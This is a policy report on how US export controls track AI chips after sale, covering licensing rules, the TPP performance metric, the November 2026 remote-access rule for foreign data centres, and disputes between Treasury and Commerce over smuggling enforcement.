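# US tracking of global AI chip flows: its use against smuggling into China and its effects on Chinese AI developers

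## How AI chips are sold and how the United States controls them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer Blackwell series. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS said the controls were meant to limit China's access to technology for modernising its military, and it listed weapons design and high-tech surveillance among its concerns.

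The controls apply when somebody sells or ships a chip. US officials know much less about what happens afterwards. Smugglers have brought some chips into China, while data centres elsewhere, many of them in Southeast Asia, rent computing power to Chinese AI developers over the internet. People who work on export controls use "visibility" to mean what the US government can find out about where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it after the sale. Most of the records that could provide this information belong to private companies.

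### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the H100, and other companies manufacture it. Nvidia holds the design files and the order book, and it publishes the chip's performance in a datasheet. BIS can read the datasheet, but it generally learns about particular orders only when a seller applies for a licence or an investigator asks.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, manufactures the chips from the design. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from a company that rents out such chips. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, knows which production process it used and how many wafers it shipped, but it may know little about what a customer's chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained in a rule on foundries that a contract can forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and that performance is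 hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer fronting for a Chinese company could therefore order a powerful chip and describe it as a weak one. BIS responded by making foundries treat advanced chips as controlled unless the designer or the packaging firm meets certain conditions. For designers that BIS has not yet fully vetted, the foundry must collect information and report it. The government receives these reports routinely, but they cover those designers and do not show where Nvidia's finished chips end up.

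In the next step, packaging, TSMC or a specialist firm mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and tests the result. A foundry that sends its wafers to an outside packager has less control over the final product. BIS gave the example of a customer who orders a chip with just under 50 billion transistors, the number that served as an official warning sign, then has the packager build it into a product that exceeds the legal limit.

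Data centres mostly buy complete servers. Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro commonly put eight H100s in one machine and record its serial number and buyer. Some sell directly to the data centre, while others go through distributors, each of which has an invoice for its own sale but may know nothing about the next one. A company shipping from the United States normally files an electronic export declaration, but there is no such US filing for a server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian buyer.

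A data centre's operator has records of who rents the machines, how many they rent and for how long, which would settle most arguments about Chinese access. These records can be scattered, because the building, the servers and the rental business may belong to different companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no standing access to them. *Part 734* of its regulations, which sets their scope, allows BIS officials to carry out checks abroad before a licence is issued and after a shipment, but they must follow the host country's laws as far as possible.

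BIS therefore learns most about a sale in advance from the licence application. Sellers don't have to apply when the law requires no licence, so the rules on which sales need one also determine much of what BIS knows.

### What counts as an export, and why US law applies in Taiwan

BIS's regulations define an export as a shipment out of the United States, a re-export as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change in the item's end use or end user within a single foreign country. If a server goes from California to Singapore and then to Malaysia, where its owner sells it to another Malaysian firm, the three steps are an export, a re-export and a transfer, and each may need its own licence. If the seller in California already intends the server for Malaysia, the regulations treat the shipment as an export to Malaysia, even if it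 stops in Singapore. None of these definitions mentions remote use of a server by a customer in another country.

BIS claims authority over US-origin goods wherever they are, and over foreign goods that contain enough controlled US content, usually more than 25 per cent by value. Those two rules would not reliably cover a chip made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule does. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product made wholly abroad, with no US content, can fall under US law because it was made with US technology, US software or US-designed equipment. BIS considers it extremely challenging to make chips above its thresholds without such tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip on the market.

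Whether a sale that falls under US law needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. When a seller applies for one, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of approval, a case-by-case policy, or a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. It added 13 Chinese organisations involved in advanced chip development in October 2023 and another 16 entities in January 2025, two of them listed under Singapore. A listed company can still buy through an unlisted one, and BIS has reported persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

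The rules also apply a broader test based on ownership. Country Group D:5 is the US list of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules usually add Macau. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of these places, wherever the company itself operates. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that this is meant to stop companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries and branches. Under this test, a seller needs a licence to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Tencent, but not to supply a Malaysian-owned data centre. Whether having Tencent as a tenant would change that came to be disputed.

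### Measuring a chip's power

The rules need a number that separates a controlled chip from an ordinary one. That number is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers in the calculation. The 2 is there because the industry conventionally counts the multiply and the add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the chip's datasheet.

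For the server version of the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for data with a regular pattern of zeros, which Nvidia says doubles performance. TPP excludes the shortcut, so the calculation halves 1,979 to 989.5 and multiplies by the bit length, 16, to get 15,832. Nvidia's 8-bit figure of 3,958 trillion gives the same TPP (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832), because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long.

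The main threshold has been 4,800 since 2023, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. According to the National Law Review (2026), Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and its B300 has 54,000. A second test, performance density, relates TPP to the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. TPP does not account for memory speed, which matters a great deal for running large models, so the H100 and H200 have the same TPP even though the H200's memory is faster. BIS now also asks for memory bandwidth when a company applies to sell such chips to China.

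### How the rules changed

- October 2022: BIS required a licence to send chips above a set performance level to China, including chips made abroad with US technology.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the thresholds, because some chips outside them were nearly as good for training AI. It also introduced the headquarters test and extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.
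- January 2025: In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions for lower-risk sales. One exception allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the bureau's press release, tied the change to an announcement by President Trump the month before.
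- 31 May 2026: BIS issued guidance that sellers still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
- November 2026: An interim final rule, in force since 19 November, restricted remote access through foreign data centres and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS did not include Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand among the countries it added in 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered them, but BIS never enforced it. In practice, a seller could send H100s to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent without applying for a licence, until the November 2026 rule required one for those four countries and Brazil.

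### Four routes to US-designed computing power

A Chinese AI developer can buy Nvidia chips under licence, obtain smuggled ones, buy them through a subsidiary abroad, or rent time on chips that someone else owns. US law has treated these routes very differently.

| Route | October 2022 to November 2023 | November 2023 to May 2025 | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
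| Licensed purchase | Legal with a licence | Legal with a licence, but presumption of denial | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips from January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips |
| Smuggling into China | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Purchase by an overseas subsidiary | Generally legal without a licence | Licence required | Disputed until the guidance of 31 May 2026 | Licence required |
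| Remote access | No express restriction | No express restriction; BIS now reads the 2023 rule as covering some of it | Same dispute | Chip supplier needs a licence above a set amount of computing power |

BIS learns the most from licensed purchases. Under the January 2026 rule, a seller must submit its customer's procedures for screening users, identify remote users in China and several other countries, and describe the physical security at the destination (Mondaq, 2026). It must also show that the combined TPP of the chips it sends to China stays below half that of the chips it ships to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Chips from Taiwan therefore enter the country on their way to China, which allows the government to collect the 25 per cent tariff that Trump imposed on them the same week. Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin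 series still cannot be sold to China.

Smuggling is the simplest case legally because anyone who brings controlled chips into China without the required licence breaks US law, whether the chips came from California or Taiwan. No policy change since 2022 has altered this.

The dispute over subsidiaries arose because the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test, which BIS had created in 2023, to another section of the regulations. The move applied to the most powerful chips and made the test part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a seller could conclude that the test no longer applied either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026), blamed this non-enforcement for the need for new guidance.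 BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had applied throughout. BIS has a fair case on the text, since its May 2025 policy concerned only the new requirements. But it took a year to clarify this, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that top chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for most of that time. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had until further notice.

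Remote access is harder to classify, because the chip never has to change hands. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the fund manager Stephen Wu told AFP in *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, published in The Korea Times days before BIS released the November rule. The law firm A&O Shearman likewise wrote in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that Chinese companies had been able to rent capacity abroad. BIS disagrees at least partly, and now maintains that the 2023 rule, which restricted exports of chips "for" a company with its head office in China, already covered a foreign data centre whose main users were such companies. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call this reading retroactive and point out that the 2023 text did not explicitly mention computing as a service. They seem right that few companies could have guessed it,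 since the rental business grew so openly. If BIS's reading stands, however, some suppliers have been breaking the law since 2023 without knowing it.

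## What the November 2026 rule requires and what it lets Washington see

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is aimed mainly at foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for five more countries, tightens the checks on chip foundries and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. In the press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments by renting chips in third countries. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, following a recent executive order. BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and could still change the rule.

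### The control on data centres

Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The section uses the 2023 headquarters test, so Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries count. Companies from the other D:5 countries and Macau count too. BIS decides applications case by case. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself simply by not asking.

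BIS did not express the threshold as a number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, to reach 12,000,000. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a figure of 334 for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000, and five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks are enough. This is a small amount of hardware for an AI data centre. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts, and 95 H100 servers draw about one megawatt.

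WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts only the computing power Chinese companies can use, not the data centre's total. A data centre with 20,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without crossing the threshold. BIS does add up usage across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as a single whole. If an operator rents Chinese companies 500 H100s in each of two linked data centres, BIS counts 1,000.

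The definition seems to leave room for a customer to split its rentals among several operators. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 and none of the ten would cross the threshold. Training one large model on all of them would require network links that might make the sites count as linked data centres, but running a finished model for users would not require such links.

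The rule also does not reach a Chinese company that rents computing power inside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed in a US data centre have never been exported.

A supplier can only judge what it knows on the day of the sale, but a data centre can take on a Chinese tenant a year later. BIS therefore treats the change of use as a separate transfer. The data centre's owner or operator must then get the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers who sell without a licence must warn their buyers about this in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

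BIS expects a supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, and to be able to hand them over, to show that the supplier did not know of a forbidden use. The checks must establish whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included this requirement so that companies could not escape the rule through a restructuring or a spin-off. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This puts commercial pressure on the data centre, because a supplier that takes the rule seriously will not sell to an operator that withholds its customer list.

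The checks must also extend beyond the immediate customer. Holland & Knight explain that the control covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. For example, if a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, trains a model and provides it to a firm in Shenzhen, the supplier of those chips may need a licence even though no Chinese company rented them.

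BIS exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed, because it considers them less of a security threat. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that a system which generates any new text, images or other content falls outside the exemption, even if it also makes recommendations. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, but the report can't establish that the computing power is used only for recommendations, because the same chips can also train a language model.

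Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with a significant volume of computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS works. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't define "significant", though it presumably means the 12,000,000 threshold, and doesn't say which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

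### Country licences and foundry checks

The second part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these five countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. When deciding whether to grant a licence, BIS will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement.

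Buyers with a US head office or a US ultimate parent are exempt if BIS gets a monthly report on the sales. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the duty to report to the buyer, but WilmerHale and Greenberg Traurig assign it to the supplier. The exemption covers only the country licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H100s to Chinese customers still falls under section 744.24.

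BIS created a separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 and kept it in the November rule. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips there unless the buyer is on an approved list. BIS vets a listed buyer once and does not review each sale. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the list includes UAE government agencies, eight American companies (among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) and two Emirati firms, G42 and Core42. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* reports that the approval of the two Emirati firms expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or pass an individual review of their compliance record.

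The foundry provisions concern a different route, in which a Chinese company designs its own chip and has it made abroad. Under the existing foundry rule, a foundry could show that an advanced chip was not controlled if BIS had vetted the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging firm confirmed a low enough transistor count. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has now withdrawn the transistor-count option for designers from certain countries, including China. Greenberg Traurig say the group also includes the five newly licensed countries. These designers must now seek BIS approval. Holland & Knight also expect the change to immediately disrupt Israeli designers, who cannot qualify for the easier of the two vetted categories.

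### The new records and who holds them

Each of these provisions creates paperwork, but only some of it goes to BIS.

| Provision | New record | Who holds it | When BIS sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre control | Licence application for a data centre serving Chinese companies above the threshold | BIS | Before the sale or change of use |
| Customer checks | The data centre's findings on its customers and their owners | Data centre and its suppliers | If it asks, or in an application |
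| Warning about later changes of use | Notice from supplier to buyer | Supplier and buyer | If it asks |
| Recommender exemption | Report on the exempt service | BIS | When the supplier files it |
| Existing services | Licence application | BIS | In time for a decision by 17 February 2027 |
| Five-country licence | Licence application | BIS | Before the sale |
| US-owned buyers in the five countries | Monthly sales report | BIS | By the first business day of the next month |
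| UAE approved list | File on each company that applies | BIS | When the company applies |
| Foundry checks | Designer's request for approval, or the foundry's licence application | BIS | Before the chips ship |

The rule gives BIS the most new information in the five countries, where sellers now have to apply before they supply a local company. BIS learns less about who uses the chips, because the data centre keeps the tenant list and chooses how much of it to show the supplier. BIS still has no routine way to see the list or the part shown to the supplier.

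The monthly reports must give product names and quantities, but they don't have to include serial numbers. An investigator who finds a server in Shenzhen therefore cannot look it up in BIS's reports and would have to ask the manufacturer for the buyer's name.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS used to say that it did not regulate rented computing power. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014, according to Legal 500. It reasoned, according to WilmerHale, that a company renting out computing power does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, also mainly covers transfers of goods, software and technology.

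The new rule is designed to stay within that law by regulating the chip. Section 744.24 is written as a restriction on exporting hardware for a particular use, a kind of restriction that export regulators have long used. The legal question is harder when a chip is already in Malaysia and its owner takes on a Chinese tenant. BIS can argue that the new tenancy is an in-country transfer, because a change of end use counts as one. A critic would answer that the chip has the same owner and sits in the same rack as before, and that the only new thing is a service.

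WilmerHale also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given BIS explicit power over remote access. BIS supported the bill, and Congress described it as an expansion of the bureau's authority, but it has not become law. This weakens BIS's claim to already have the power but does not defeat it, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has. The rule looks least open to legal challenge when applied to an ordinary sale to a data centre with known Chinese customers, and most open when it imposes a duty on operators who were never party to an export.

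A second dispute concerns BIS's claim that its October 2023 rule already covered some rentals. BIS now says that the rule's phrase "for an entity" with a Chinese head office always covered more than direct delivery. On this reading, it also covered chips that a Chinese company bought, directly or through others, and chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke the rule on this reading to report themselves.

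The 50 per cent test and the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP catch different data centres. A small operator that rents all of its 600 H100s to one Chinese company fails the 50 per cent test but stays below the threshold. A large operator that rents 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies passes the 50 per cent test but is far over the threshold. BIS can therefore call section 744.24 new without contradicting its claim about 2023.

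The claim itself is weaker. Legal 500 states flatly that US export controls did not bar such rentals before November, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past deployments "contestable". The guidance of May 2026 weakens it further, because it let genuine data-centre operators keep using their chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* both report that this applied only if the operators' activities were otherwise consistent with the regulations. An operator whose main tenant was Chinese would naturally have felt reassured, but on BIS's present reading it may never have met that condition.

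This affects what BIS can see as well as whether the rule is fair. BIS wants data centres to describe their Chinese business by February, but some would be describing conduct that BIS considers to have been illegal since 2023. A well-advised operator may quietly drop the customer instead, and BIS would then have no record of a relationship it particularly wanted to know about.

### Two broader designs

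The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licence requirement, would have produced many more licence applications. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), suppliers could ship freely to a group of 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year were also exempt.

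The rule included a separate authorisation for big cloud companies, which would have let a trusted company from the United States or certain allied countries build data centres around the world. The company would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country, and report to BIS. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) of the most advanced unpublished models.

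In March 2026 the press reported on a draft of another worldwide licensing system, this time under the Trump administration, with tiers at about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. BIS did not adopt these tiers in November. Even if all the chips were H100s, the 100,000-chip tier would begin at about 130 times the computing power that triggers the November rule's section 744.24.

Both designs would have given Washington a better view of large projects. A government planning a national AI campus could hardly have avoided applying for a licence. Smuggling is harder to detect, because a smuggler can split an order. Ten front companies could each have bought 1,700 H100s a year under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception, 17,000 in all, as long as they hid any Chinese parent. The five-country licence has no such minimum quantity, so a front company in Malaysia now needs a licence for its first server.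 The November rule therefore gives Washington a better view of small buyers in those five countries than the AI Diffusion Rule would have, but it often reveals less elsewhere.

Worldwide licensing also raises a political objection, because it gives Washington something to bargain with. If every large data centre in an allied country needs American permission, the US government can ask for investment, tariff concessions or diplomatic support in return, none of which is related to smuggling. Morrison Foerster notes that US partners and allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration dropped it.

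The November rule is narrower, but the objection still applies to some of it. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, or import restrictions, which are a tool of trade policy. The UAE got easier treatment after BIS cited both its military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion.

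BIS has few powers of its own abroad and needs host governments to inspect buildings and open company records, so some pressure on them is hard to avoid. But a government that suspects the licence is really about tariffs has less reason to share those records and more reason to look for a supplier that doesn't ask for them.

### From visibility to less smuggling

The case for collecting all this information rests on an argument that its supporters rarely spell out:

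1. The rules create records of where chips go and who uses them.
2. The records are accurate.
3. Somebody compares them with each other and with the chips themselves.
4. When something does not match, somebody acts on it.
5. Smugglers cannot cheaply switch to a route without records.

A system that works half the time still makes smuggling riskier and more expensive, but a serious failure at any one step can waste the effort spent on the others.

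Smugglers don't apply for licences, but this weakens the first premise only somewhat, because nearly every smuggled Nvidia chip starts out in a legitimate order, and the first sale leaves a record. The trail usually ends when the chips are resold. In the five countries, a resale now needs a licence too, so a buyer that no longer has its servers and never applied to transfer them is suspect. A buyer in Japan can still receive chips without a country licence, so BIS depends there on the data-centre control and on whatever the supplier knows.

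Accuracy is a bigger problem. Some of the people who fill in the forms have the most to hide, and a front company can name a respectable local director and a plausible data centre. BIS's presumption of knowledge works well when a data centre refuses to answer, but much less well when it sends a complete but false answer, because the supplier can then show BIS complete paperwork and say it had no reason for doubt. Even an honest operator may be unable to trace who controls a customer owned through several layers of holding companies.

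Comparison is difficult because the records are scattered. Suppose Dell and Supermicro each sell 400 H100s to the same operator, which rents all of them to Chinese companies. Together the chips exceed the threshold, but each supplier's own shipment is below it, and neither will see the total unless the operator's customer checks reveal it. BIS could connect the two sales if both needed a licence or appeared in monthly reports. In other countries, it would have to know to ask. Because the monthly reports lack serial numbers, counting boxes in a warehouse also doesn't prove that they are the boxes in the report. This premise seems the easiest to repair, since manufacturers already record serial numbers and BIS could require them in the reports.

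If BIS finds a mismatch, its officials cannot seize a server in Johor, and the host country's law limits what they may inspect. BIS can cut the company off from future American chips. That is a severe threat to an established operator that will want the next generation of hardware, but it matters little to a shell company set up to make one purchase and then be abandoned. Monthly reporting also makes it hard for BIS to act in time, because a chip sold on the first of the month may have been in China for weeks when the report arrives.

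Smugglers could still reroute chips through countries the rule doesn't name. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among the importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review. Much of that hardware served the legal rental trade, so the imports don't measure smuggling, but they show how fast demand can move to places with looser rules. BIS has now tightened the rules for these four countries and Brazil. It can add others, but only after it notices that the trade has moved. The data-centre control is harder to avoid by rerouting because it applies everywhere outside the United States, but it was written for rentals and depends on checking tenants, which a smuggler who ships the chips on to China doesn't have.

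The two parts of the rule may even work against each other. National Law Review asks why anyone would have smuggled chips into China when a nearby data centre could apparently rent them out legally. If BIS now makes renting much harder, some Chinese customers will give up, some will turn to Chinese-made chips, and some may be willing to pay smugglers more.

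## Which officials pushed for closer tracking and who resisted

The November rule came after about a year of argument inside the Trump administration over companies suspected of passing chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, wanted tougher action. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, reportedly held it back. They argued mostly about which companies to blacklist and which chips China could buy. Tracking chips after the sale was mainly Congress's concern, and Nvidia's industry association opposed a bill to require it.

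Bessent, Trump and Nvidia have stated their positions publicly. Much of what the press has reported about Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, comes from unnamed officials, some of whom probably disagreed with them.

As early as July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification, a technical check of which country a chip is operating in, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the plan with Rubio and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Kratsios's signature is firmer evidence of his position than any anonymous account, but it doesn't show whether he wanted the checks to be compulsory.

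### The dispute between Treasury and Commerce

The public dispute was over Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that Treasury, the Department of War, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Lotz's *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (2026). Commerce chairs the committee that reviews new listings. According to International Business Times UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*, the committee consults Treasury only when appropriate, so Bessent could press for a listing but not issue one.

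Anonymous sources told Axios that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, and that Kessler had responded to warnings by saying the decision was Lutnick's. One source said Rubio drafted a memorandum about the security concerns, which was hand-delivered to Lutnick in May 2026. The memorandum would be strong evidence of what Lutnick knew, but the report of it relies on that source alone.

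Axios also described a meeting in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. Bessent reportedly asked why Megaspeed wasn't on the list, and Lutnick replied that he would look into it. Two people gave CNN a similar account, according to Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy*. A Commerce spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said on the record that the two men had no such conversation. Bessent would say only that officials don't repeat what is said in that room, as Rogelberg reported in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (2026). Whether or not this exchange took place, Bessent made the same complaint on television the following week.

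The sources said Lutnick had held back because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. Trump later said, on 16 November, that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid angering China, according to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026). He has also argued that antagonising China during trade talks would make no sense, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*, a Wall Street Journal article.

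The administration had shown such caution before. In 2025 Commerce extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed one, but the administration shelved the change after Beijing threatened retaliation, as David Feith, a former Trump administration official, told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The trade explanation began with anonymous sources, but this precedent makes it credible. The explanation is less convincing as a defence, because according to Bessent the Trade Representative, whose office negotiates trade deals, also wanted the listing.

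Lutnick may have had other reasons too. According to Mint, he saw merit in Nvidia's argument that it is better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The New York Times reported that Trump officials had asked the cloud company Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent. Kessler told them Lutnick objected because cancelling would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. If this is accurate, Commerce was defending a rental to a Chinese company months before BIS issued a rule against many such rentals. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, as Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

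Commerce says it did act on Megaspeed. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, it said it opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. BIS agents and Singaporean officers then inspected Megaspeed's premises, and the Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation, according to Freedom Bunker. A criminal case can be a good reason to delay a listing, since prosecutors may not want to alert a suspect, but the inspection had presumably already alerted Megaspeed.

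The case can't explain why Commerce added no other companies to the Entity List. By the New York Times's count, the department went more than a year without adding any company, the longest gap in 18 years. On 23 November it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. Lutnick is due to testify publicly on 17 December, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*.

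### Why BIS named other authors for its own rule

Two days after Bessent's interview, BIS released the remote access rule and said in a statement that the National Security Council and Bessent's department had written it, but did not explain why. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

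The most likely explanation is that the statement is true. Bessent runs the Treasury, and Rubio, as National Security Adviser, directs the council's staff, so BIS named the offices of the two men who had pushed hardest for tighter controls. Commerce may also have wanted to distance itself from a rule that would annoy Beijing and some of Nvidia's customers, or the other two offices may have wanted the credit. No official involved has publicly explained the wording.

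BIS now has to administer a rule that it says others wrote. Its staff must decide on licence applications, read the monthly reports and choose which data centres to question. A reluctant Commerce Department could weaken the rule without amending it, by approving applications freely or seldom asking for customer records.

### Trump's position

Bessent said on CNBC that Trump had made it very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chip above the A100, a 2020 model, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. That does not match Trump's policy since December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell or Rubin chips.

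Unnamed officials told the Wall Street Journal that Rubio and Bessent had believed the president agreed with the stricter controls they were preparing. Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Trump and recommended the H200 sales, and the White House dropped the plans. This account is plausible because Trump later pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back after Huang resigned in November. On 4 December, he told reporters, "At some point, we are going to have to get back to making chips."

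These remarks are about what Nvidia may sell and who should run the company. They don't show how closely Trump wants the government to track chips after they are sold.

### What Congress wants

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese companies were obtaining advanced American chips through lawful purchases, foreign cloud services and smuggling networks. It also found that weak enforcement and limited penalties were not deterring violations. The committee called restrictions on cloud access "non-existent", so it evidently interpreted the 2023 rule differently from how BIS does now.

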